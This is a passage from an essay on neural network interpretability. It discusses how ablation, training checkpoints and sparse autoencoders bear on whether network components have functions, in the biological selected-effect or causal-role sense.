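
However, McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout. Dropout may still be part of the explanation in GPT-2 small, but compensation can arise without it. More ablations of GPT-2 small could not have shown this, because that model was trained with dropout.

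Why compensation exists remains an open question. McGrath and colleagues point out that such ablations never happen in ordinary use, so the ability to compensate for them seems wasteful. They conjecture that gradient descent sometimes breaks a component during training, which would give an advantage to networks that can work without it.

Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that many heads can respond to the same sign that a task still needs doing. An early head that does the task may also remove the sign, so later heads do nothing. Removing the early head leaves the sign in place, and a later head responds. This explanation fits their finding that backup heads began copying names when given the activations that the name mover heads normally receive. However, previous token and induction heads do not seem to have similar replacements.

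At least some compensation is probably a by-product. Language models rescale their running total of activations to a standard size before producing an output. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains and restores part of the lost score. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 percent of the compensation, which they had first assumed was purposeful self-repair. The rescaling would partly compensate for a removed head whether or not doing so had ever helped a network during training.

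An intervention can become part of a component's history if someone acts on the result, as developers do when they delete a network's least useful units. But the evidence for that history is the record of what the developers deleted and why. A later ablation of the finished network could give the same result even if no such record existed.

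## Evidence from the training history

A selected-effect claim is about how a component came to exist, so the training run is the obvious place to look for evidence. Researchers can record and ablate components in each checkpoint. They can also repeat the training with one thing changed, which biologists can rarely do with evolution.

### Saphra's argument

Naomi Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, argues for using a network's training history to interpret it. Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, uses "creationism" to mean the habit of studying only the finished network. The essay compares this to the old European belief that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick in its nest was being hospitable. The feeding is easy to see, but it takes some knowledge of how cuckoos evolved to recognise that the chick is a parasite and the bird has been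 tricked.

Saphra thinks a finished network may contain parts that only look essential. Some may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and others may be by-products that never helped the network. A part may also have mattered only because something else had to build on it, as animals had to sense light before they could evolve complex eyes.

Ablating a component does not always show what it does. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra imagines a neuron whose removal makes a model worse at French. The neuron may simply interact strongly with the rest of the model, so the damage would reveal little about its function. Saphra explains in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* how this could happen with a vestigial part. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of every French word, and the model later learns a better method and starts subtracting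 3 elsewhere to cancel the head's output. Removing only the head leaves French words 3 points too low, although the model would work well with both the head and the subtraction removed.

Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. A part that the finished network doesn't need may have been necessary during training for the network to reach its final form, much as webbing that first evolved for gliding may be a step towards wings.

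Saphra thinks some claims need no training history. Researchers can show from a finished network that a neuron activates when some property is present, or that some information is still accessible. Saphra notes that even in ancient times people could tell that "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The joke about brains shows that a function that seems obvious can be wrong. Saphra also accepts that establishing causes requires experiments on the training itself, not just observation of it.

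The concession covers most causal-role claims. The cancelled head is a problem for those claims too, but a researcher could find the cancellation by tracing the head's output through the finished model. Saphra's argument is stronger when the question is why a component is there, because the finished network does not contain the answer.

### What a selected-effect claim requires

To show that a component has a certain selected-effect function, a researcher would need evidence that:

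1. the component had the effect during training;
2. the effect lowered the error, or whatever else the training objective measured; and
3. training strengthened or kept the component for that reason.

In the small network, the connection with weight v1 meets all three conditions. The hidden unit h1 meets only the first two, because training changed only the output weights.

The third condition is the hardest to establish in a large network. Each weight affects the output in many ways and on many examples, and an effect that helped lower the error can occur alongside one that did not. Similarly, a polar bear's coat is both warm and heavy, but only the warmth helped bears survive.

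### Attention heads that track grammar

Saphra's main example concerns BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues studied BERT after training and found that some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One head might link a verb to its object, and another an adjective to its noun. In the same year Elena Voita and colleagues, who also studied a trained model, found that removing such heads did more damage than removing others.

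In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) asked whether this structure helps a model with grammar. They picked the best head for each grammatical relation and measured how often its strongest link led to the right word. They tested grammatical ability on 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5.

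Across 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points, the strength of the structure did not correlate significantly with either prediction error or grammatical ability. The structure might be a by-product, or the models might have differed too little in its strength for any benefit to be visible.

Chen and colleagues then trained three models of their own and tracked them during training. At about step 20,000, the structure appeared abruptly and the error began a steep fall that lasted until about step 30,000. Grammatical ability jumped as soon as the structure levelled off. We would expect this order if the ability depended on the structure, although some third change could have produced both.

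To test this, they added a term to the training objective:

prediction error + λ × attention between grammatically linked words.

Training lowers the total, so a positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Treatment of the structure | Prediction error | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
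| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability. The models still scored well above 0.5, so they must have found other ways to handle some of the grammar. Promoting the structure made it and the grammatical ability appear sooner, but left the models much worse at predicting words.

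When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure, the error began to fall sharply at around step 6,000, much earlier than usual. Brief suppression slightly reduced the error, though this advantage faded with longer training, and the small difference in grammar scores was not significant. If they suppressed the structure for too long, it never appeared suddenly, even after they stopped. They think the structure competes with another strategy, which seems to rely more on distant words.

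These experiments meet the first condition and provide good evidence for the second, since the structure appeared as the error fell and models without it ended up with more errors. However, the added term may have changed something else as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause could be something closely associated with the structure. But they also found that the gain in grammar still came after the structure when they changed the structure's timing.

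The third condition is still an inference, because the added term penalized or rewarded the structure directly without changing what the structure achieved. Training tends to avoid any structure with a large enough penalty, however useful it is. In the models with promotion, training rewarded the attention pattern directly, so the pattern exists partly because of that reward and not only because it helped predict words. Two models could therefore have the same grammatical heads with different selected effects.

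### Neurons that respond to one class

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos used the same kind of experiment in *Selectivity considered harmful* to study neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats. They trained image classifiers to lower

classification error − α × average selectivity.

A negative α discourages selective neurons.

Reducing selectivity affected accuracy differently in each network. In ResNet18, trained on a set of small photographs called Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. ResNet20, trained on a simpler set, was equally accurate with selectivity 2.5 times lower, and lost only about 2 percent when selectivity was close to zero. A third network, VGG16, lost about 0.5 percent when selectivity fell to a fifth of its usual level. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks.

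Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if researchers prevent highly selective neurons from developing, a model's "performance actually improves". Performance did improve in ResNet18, but it stayed the same or became slightly worse in the other two networks tested.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked that the networks had not moved the selectivity from single neurons to directions in activation space. They conclude that selective neurons are largely unnecessary for these tasks. But this does not show that the neurons do nothing in an ordinary network. An animal can survive with an artificial pump, but the function of its original heart was still to pump blood. The accuracy figures also come from images the networks had not trained on, whereas gradient descent responds only to errors on the training images. Selective neurons could have lowered the training error, and so have a selected effect, while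 making ResNet18 worse at classifying new images.

In a later study of when selectivity matters, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Leavitt, Morcos and others trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 90 passes through its training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. In the early and middle layers it then fell over the next few passes, though not to zero. Ablating the most selective neurons in these layers generally did more damage early in training than later.

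Discouraging selectivity in these layers from the start of training reduced accuracy on both training images and new ones. Discouraging it only after the first pass through the training data made little difference. The researchers therefore call the remaining selective neurons a vestige of early training. The last layers are an exception, because selectivity stayed high there and the network continued to depend on it.

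This is good evidence that selectivity was useful early on, but weaker evidence about why. Even in the early passes, removing random neurons from the early and middle layers did more damage than removing the most selective ones. The researchers suspect that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut while the layers are still doing much the same thing, but say the mechanism remains unknown. Selectivity might have lowered the error directly or helped the network learn something else that did.

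### Following components across checkpoints

Other researchers track many components through training without altering it. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied a crosscoder to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features shared by several checkpoints and measures how strong each feature is in each checkpoint.

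Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed before training began, dipped and recovered at around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form at around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Training did not create the features in the first group, and their gradual fading suggests that it usually did not strengthen them for their effects either.

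Ge and colleagues also studied how the smaller model chooses a plural verb in phrases like "The teachers near the desk are". Three different features made the largest contribution at different times during training. One marks compound subjects and phrases like "near the desk", and the other two mark where such phrases end. At each checkpoint, the researchers could disrupt the model's performance by removing a few dozen features, or largely restore it by keeping only those.

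The choice of dictionary limits what such a study can find. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, followed concepts such as "Newton's laws" through 25 checkpoints of a larger Pythia model. Fewer than 3 percent of the concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99 percent were active at the end. But they trained their autoencoder only on the final checkpoint, so it could not reveal features that had appeared and then vanished. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) describes how to avoid this by training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and matching the features afterwards, though the results then depend on the quality of the matching.

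A model can also keep an ability while changing the parts that provide it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter Pythia model learned subject-verb agreement early in training. At first, an attention head in layer 15 was mainly responsible for carrying the subject's number to the verb, but by the end of training a head in layer 13 had taken over that role.

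*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows three heads in one layer on another task. One helped early, another was prominent at step 3,000, and a third was still helping at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved performance on the task.

Turnover may be even greater among neurons. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) finds that a model's behaviour can settle while the neurons responsible for it keep changing. It also cites a study that traced 906 facts to neurons in the language model OLMo-7B. The top 1 percent of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2 percent between checkpoints tens of thousands of training steps apart.

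A researcher can't infer a component's history from the history of an ability. Even if a model has handled subject-verb agreement since early in training, the attention head that now carries the subject's number may have taken over much later. Checkpoints can show when a component began to have an effect and, with ablation, whether that effect lowered the error at the time, but they don't by themselves establish that training strengthened the component because of that effect.

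### Which examples strengthened a component

One way to investigate the third condition is to find the training examples that strengthened a component. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this for induction heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. If "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, an induction head raises the score of "Potter" as the next word.

For each training example, the researchers estimated how it would change the head's own weights and whether that change would make the head better at finding repeated patterns. They then retrained four small Pythia models over the period when the heads normally form. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10 percent of the total, made the heads form later or weakened them. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had no such effect.

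Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as computer code and tables of data. This is what we would expect if training strengthened the heads because they copy, since copying is especially helpful for predicting repetitive text. The models eventually developed heads of similar strength even without the influential examples. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the training text as a whole produces the heads, and that particular examples mostly affect how fast they form.

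The evidence still depends on an assumption about why repetitive examples strengthen the heads. An experimenter could test this assumption by keeping the examples but removing the benefit of copying.

### Making an effect stop paying

Biologists have a natural version of this test. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with markings that differ from one female to the next. According to *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, the markings help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests, though European scientists first took them for camouflage. If markings like these persist because they help birds detect parasites, they should fade where there are no parasites. Ornithologists have seen this happen in a species that spread to an island without any.

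The equivalent test would start with a trained network that already has the component. The researcher would change the training so that the component's supposed effect no longer lowered the error, keep everything else the same, and continue training. If the component weakened, but did not weaken under a similar change unrelated to the effect, then the effect had kept it in place.

The result depends on the training procedure. Suppose we change the loss so that it ignores the small network's errors on inputs where only x1 is on. Passing on x1 then no longer reduces the loss, but under plain gradient descent v1 stays near 1 because no gradient lowers it.

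Suppose that every round also shrinks each weight by a tenth of its value, a procedure called weight decay. In ordinary training, v1 settles at about 0.83, where each round's correction of 0.083 balances the decay. If we stop counting errors on x1, v1 falls to 0.75 after one round, 0.675 after two and 0.29 after ten. If we stop counting errors on x2 instead, v1 stays at 0.83. We would expect this if v1 is this large because it passes on x1.

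A component that has lost its benefit may not fade if the training procedure doesn't remove idle parts. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that a neuron stops contributing when the credit it receives from training is small compared with forces such as weight decay. In a language model with 30 million weights, one common way of applying decay left 24 percent of the MLP neurons nearly unused, while another left only 0.9 percent. Before testing whether a component fades, a researcher should check that components known to be useless fade under the chosen procedure.

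Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to running this test on induction heads. They trained a model with a billion weights and ignored its errors on every token that it could have predicted by copying. For example, the prediction of "Potter" did not count when it followed "Harry" for the second time in a passage. They excluded 31.7 percent of the training tokens in this way.

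After 5,000 steps, a model that gained nothing from copying during training could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for an ordinary model. A control model, trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, scored 93.5 percent. The first model also had fewer and weaker induction heads. By the end of training, it did about as well as the ordinary model on 34 tasks that call for more than copying, such as naming a country's capital, so the method did not simply damage it.

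This is stronger evidence for the third condition than the experiments on grammar, because Şahin and colleagues did not penalise the heads themselves. But their method penalised copying as well as removing its benefit. They ignored cases where copying would give the right answer but still counted cases where it would give the wrong one, as when "Harry" appears again and the next word is "laughed" rather than the word that followed it before. The model's ability to continue repeated passages of natural text declined during training, which they attribute to a growing incentive not to repeat. A cleaner test would ignore both kinds of case.

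*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models that remove much of the benefit without adding this penalty. A special module does the copying, which leaves less error for attention heads to correct. In one test, the rest of the model had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size.

Both studies used models trained from scratch, so the results show that induction heads largely fail to form when copying has no benefit. This supports the claim that ordinary models have induction heads because they copy. The results do not show that copying still maintains the heads at the end of training. Testing that would require removing the benefit of copying for a model that already has them.

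### Components that have lost their use

This difference between forming and maintaining a component matters on the modern-history view, which counts as functions only the effects that recently kept a part in place. Griffiths measured "recent" by how soon a useless trait starts to regress. In the small network with weight decay, an idle weight halves in about seven rounds, so the recent past is perhaps the last few rounds. Under plain gradient descent, an idle weight never shrinks, so this measure doesn't define a recent past. We could instead ask whether the component is still useful, as the "Continuing Usefulness" account suggests.

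The selective neurons in the early and middle layers of ResNet-50 are the best candidates for components that have lost a function. They seem to have helped during the first of 90 passes through the training images and to have made little difference after that. If any past benefit is enough to give a component a function, they still have the function of supporting those early classifications. On the modern-history view, they have lost that function, as the appendix has lost its own, and are not malfunctioning.

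The two attention heads whose removal improved performance by step 32,000 are less clearly vestigial. The researchers tested them on one task, and the heads may have become useful for another, as ostrich wings did when they were no longer used for flight. Şahin and colleagues cite evidence from Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt that some induction heads later switch to other roles in learning from a prompt, but this evidence is only correlational. To show that a head is vestigial, a researcher would have to measure its effect on the error over the whole range of training text.

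Ablation can make a useless head look useful if other parts have adjusted to cancel its output, because those adjustments remain after the head is removed and raise the error. To check for this, a researcher could remove the head and continue training briefly. If the error soon returned to its old level, the damage might have come only from those adjustments. But other parts might instead have learned to do the head's job, so the researcher would still need to look at what had changed.

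A by-product can look like a vestigial component in the finished network, because removing either one does no harm. Researchers can distinguish them by removing the component from earlier checkpoints. If this raises the error at any of them, the component was once useful. If removing it never makes a difference, it was probably a by-product, unless other components were doing the same job all along.

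## Which unit a function belongs to

Before researchers remove a component from earlier checkpoints, they have to decide what counts as one component. This is easy with a heart, which has visible edges. A network's designers built it from neurons, heads and weights, but the parts that best explain its behaviour may have different boundaries. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and to check it against larger and smaller units.

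### How neurons could mix unrelated concepts

Researchers first used neurons as the unit but largely abandoned them because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Suppose an image network has only two neurons but has to keep track of cat faces, car fronts and trees. It could use these activations:

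| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car front | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Tree | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 responds equally to cats and cars, so nobody could tell which is present from that neuron alone. A later unit can detect cats by using the cat's pair of numbers as weights. When a cat is present, this unit's sum is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1. Similar units for cars and trees each have a sum of about −0.5. If the units turn negative sums into 0, only the cat unit responds.

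The scheme works less well when features occur together. When a cat and a car are both present, the two neurons' activations are 0 and 1, and the cat and car units each get only 0.5. When all three features are present, both activations are 0 and the network detects nothing. Superposition is therefore useful mainly when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes other ways a neuron can respond to unrelated things. For example, two neurons could represent two features, one along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are at right angles.

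Cummins's account allows one neuron to have several functions. But the cat direction explains how the network recognises cats better than either neuron alone, because the later unit responds to that direction. Olah and colleagues took this view in 2020, calling features "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and identifying them with directions.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them, and they usually use a sparse autoencoder. It is trained to reconstruct the network's activations accurately while using few features at a time. Researchers choose how many features its dictionary contains, and some hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the network's true features.

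Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They compared eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 small.

In one of their methods, Leask and colleagues copy a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing information that the feature carries. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the one with 768 had nothing similar. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the copy adds it a second time. They found many features of both kinds.

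Some of the overlap comes from features splitting. Earlier researchers had found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, including one for letters and one for digits.

Features can also merge. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with only one. The autoencoder's training favours the nine because they describe each input with fewer features, even if the network itself keeps colour and shape separate.

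To look for merged features in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It described each direction using about four of 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time. However, the parts explained only about 55 percent of the variation in the original directions. Leask and colleagues doubt that any one dictionary size is right and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

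Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a direction within about 45 degrees of it, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, while about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. With ten times as much training, about 8 percent were still unstable.

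Removing unstable features damaged the model much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. But the unstable features were not just noise, because together, those in one dictionary covered nearly the same subspace, or set of possible combinations of directions, as those in another. Similarly, we can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east, or by its distance north-east and south-east.

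Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a direction found for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

If different runs divide a subspace differently, the subspace is a better candidate for a causal role than any one feature in it. But a feature that appears in every run is not necessarily a real unit of the network. The 96 autoencoders were all trained to use few features, so they might all have merged "blue" and "square" in the same way.

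### The 2026 case for neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to abandon neurons. Cammarata had helped write the 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, whose example of superposition was a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Olah and colleagues thought the network stored the car there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. In the two-neuron example, the equivalent would be that no later unit uses the weights 0.87 and 0.5 to detect cats.

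The image model in that essay, InceptionV1, had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements to deep network design, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions of the network covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car instead of one, but did not combine unrelated concepts.

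Cammarata also audited the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". By a preliminary estimate, about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs.

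In a companion study, Tigges and colleagues examined a model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's error by only 2.9 percent. They also traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, which comes closer to identifying a causal role than listing top-activating examples does. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were polysemantic. Using written descriptions of the neurons, they could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text.

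Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the model's running total. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In at most about 1 percent of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

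The 1 percent figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer responds to two unrelated subjects but, at least in these cases, has the same effect.

Neurons may also be practical units for tracing circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features, and they built a method that traces circuits through the neurons directly.

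Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like superposition does occur in the running total that layers share, where there is much more need to save space. She argues that if it also occurred in MLP neurons, the interference would create too much noise. If this is right, neurons are good units for describing MLP layers, and directions are better for describing what passes between layers.

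Some evidence points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that single neurons explain AlexNet less completely and less clearly than principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. This result may not apply to current models, however. AlexNet is an early image classifier, and Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's confusing neurons to problems with that model's older design.

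Another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their error may rise by only 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear role, an analysis that lists them all would be too long for anyone to read.

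### Parts of the weights

Other methods divide up the weights instead of the activations. They split the network's weights into simpler parts that add up to the original, choosing the parts so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs:

first output = 3·x1 + 1·x2

second output = 1·x1 + 3·x2.

We can divide its weights into two parts. Part S adds 2·(x1 + x2) to both outputs. Part D adds (x1 − x2) to the first output and subtracts it from the second. When x1 and x2 are equal, we could remove D without changing either output. Each weight of 3 is made up of 2 from S and 1 from D, so S and D are not groups of individual weights.

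Linsefors cites VPD, a method of this kind from the interpretability company Goodfire. It yielded fewer active parts in MLP layers than there are neurons, which counts against the idea that those layers perform many more computations than they have neurons.

A part of the weights can also have its own training history. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input times the error in its output. When x1 and x2 are equal, the two weights leading to a given output change by the same amount, so D does not change. Only examples in which x1 and x2 differ can strengthen or weaken D.

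But there are many ways to divide the same four weights, such as making one part for each output. A method designed to use few parts per input could therefore produce a division that reflects the method rather than the network, as an autoencoder might with the blue square. The parts must also add up to the real weights, which is at least one extra constraint.

### Algorithms that outlast their components

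The algorithm a network follows is sometimes its most stable feature. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Curt Tigges, Jack Merullo and others, which found that models can keep much the same algorithm across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. The Pythia model that learned subject-verb agreement may be an example, since a head in layer 13 took over from one in layer 15.

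This is easy to describe in terms of causal roles. The algorithm has a step that carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb, and whichever head performs that step has that function. If another head takes over the step, a claim about the step can remain true even though the claim that the original head performs it has become false.

On the selected-effect account, the later head needs its own history to have a function. It is not a copy of the earlier head, so it can't inherit a function the way a heart inherits one from earlier hearts. Training may have strengthened each head separately because each reduced the same kind of error. Bird and bat wings similarly share the function of flying, though they evolved separately.

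We could instead assign the function to the whole algorithm, which would have a longer history than either head. But gradient descent computes gradients for weights, not algorithms. The algorithm lasts only because training keeps favouring weights that carry it out.

### What each account needs from a unit

On a causal-role account, a function can belong to any unit that a good analysis uses, whether a neuron, a direction, a circuit or something like part S. Units of different sizes can appear in the same explanation, just as an explanation of circulation can mention muscle cells, valves and the whole heart.

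Two analyses can still divide the same activity differently. The six-feature dictionary represents a blue square as a combination of blue and square, while the nine-feature dictionary has a single feature for the combination. A researcher could compare them by giving the network a blue hexagon. If the network represents colour separately, it should respond to the hexagon's blueness as it does to the square's. The nine-feature dictionary gives no reason to expect this.

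A selected-effect account needs a unit that exists, or has its present form, because of its effects. Weights can last through training, but activations can't because they disappear after each input. In the original small network, training changed only the output weights, so h1 had no selection history of its own. Most neurons are better candidates because training also changes the weights leading into them.

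To see why this matters, suppose that h1 now multiplies x1 by a weight u1, and that training adjusts both u1 and v1. Let u1 start at 0.5 and v1 at 0.4. When only x1 is on, the output is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. With a learning rate of 0.5, the changes are

rise in u1 = 0.5 × 0.8 × v1 = 0.16

rise in v1 = 0.5 × 0.8 × u1 = 0.2.

If v1 had been 0, u1 would not have changed in this round. What h1 responds to therefore depends partly on how it affects the output. This is a good reason to treat a neuron and its weights as one unit when looking for selected effects.

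It is harder to say where a circuit begins and ends. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes once thinking of circuits as "units of selection" that might even protect themselves from gradient descent, but now thinks the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a circuit. The essay suggests looking for things that training selects together. The weights u1 and v1 are a simple case. In a large network, however, the slope for each weight depends on many others, so being selected together is a matter of degree.

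### Genes, organisms and groups

Biologists have had a similar dispute over the units of selection. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins argued that selection ultimately favours genes, because copies of a gene can last for many generations while every organism dies. Others replied that selection acts on organisms, since it is whole animals that escape predators or starve. David Hull separated the two ideas by distinguishing replicators, such as genes, which pass on their structure through copying, from interactors, such as organisms, which interact with their environment as wholes.

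Selection may also act on groups. Lewontin discussed the myxoma virus, which became less deadly after people released it among rabbits in Australia. Within one rabbit, a strain that multiplies faster should outnumber the others. But mosquitoes spread the virus by biting living rabbits, so a group of viruses that kills its rabbit quickly has less chance to spread.

The distinction between these levels matters most when what benefits one harms another. The fruit-fly gene segregation distorter, for example, spreads by disabling rival sperm even though it can harm the flies that carry it. An equivalent weight would grow even though it increased the network's error. Gradient descent does not favour such weights, because it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the whole network's error, at least when the steps are small. One of the main reasons biologists have for choosing between levels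 therefore does not apply to training on a single objective.

Hull's distinction is still useful. Weights resemble genes because they carry structure from one training step to the next, although they persist rather than copy themselves. The training objective scores only the whole network's output, so the network resembles an organism, and its neurons and circuits are more like organs.

An organ can have a function without being a unit of selection. Hearts do not copy themselves or survive alone, and on Neander's definition natural selection favours the genotype that produces them. Likewise, a neuron or a direction could have a selected-effect function if its effects explain why training gave certain weights their current values.

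### Whether a feature can inherit a function

A dictionary feature seems to have a weaker claim to a function, because researchers use a separate tool to find it after training. But the tool may have found a pattern that the network already used. If so, the pattern could have a derived function in Millikan's sense, which is a function that comes from whatever produced it.

The cat direction could have such a function. When a cat face appears, the weights leading into the two neurons produce the activations 0.87 and 0.5, which a later unit uses to recognise the cat. If training set these weights as it did because the resulting pattern reduced errors on cats, the weights have the function of helping the network recognise cats, and the pattern can inherit that function. An autoencoder that finds the direction doesn't create this function, just as an anatomist who discovers a gland doesn't create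 the gland's function.

The "blue square" feature is different if the network handles colour and shape separately. In that case, training favoured one set of weights because they helped with blue things and another because they helped with squares. The combined pattern occurs whenever blue and square are both present, but training did not favour any weights for producing the combination. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* weights that produce it but not selection *for* producing it. The combination could have a function of its own if some later unit responded only to blue squares and training had shaped the earlier weights to supply that unit with the combination.

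The car feature that seemed to spread across dog neurons fails for another reason. Trained weights produced the pattern, but if Cammarata is right that nothing later uses it, the pattern could not have lowered the error by carrying information about cars, so it has no function of that kind to inherit. For an unstable dictionary feature, we would need to know whether later weights use that particular direction or the whole subspace. If they use the whole subspace, a function might belong to the subspace but not to the feature.

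A researcher could test such a claim by removing the benefit during further training, as with the weight v1 under weight decay. For the cat direction, the researcher would stop counting errors that depend on recognising cats and check whether the weights that produce the direction weaken. The researcher should fix the direction before the test begins. If the researcher trained a new autoencoder at every checkpoint, the feature might disappear only because the new dictionary divided the same activations differently.

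## When a component can be said to malfunction

A doctor may say that a weak heart is malfunctioning, and people often say the same of a language model that invents a fact. Both remarks assume that something has a function and is failing to perform it. The causal-role and selected-effect accounts disagree about whether a component can have a function that it is unable to perform. A network can give a bad answer even when every component does what training favoured.

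### Losing a function or failing to perform it

In the version of the small network where training sets both the weight u1 leading into h1 and the weight v1 leading out of it, a fault in the computer's memory could later change v1 to 0. The unit h1 would still respond to x1, but its response would no longer reach the output.

Cummins would say that h1 has lost the function of carrying x1 to the output, because a part must be able to perform its function, and after the fault no input can make h1 affect the output. The part does not have to be performing its function at the moment. A freshwater protozoan's vacuole has the function of removing excess water even when there is none to remove, as long as it would remove some in the right circumstances.

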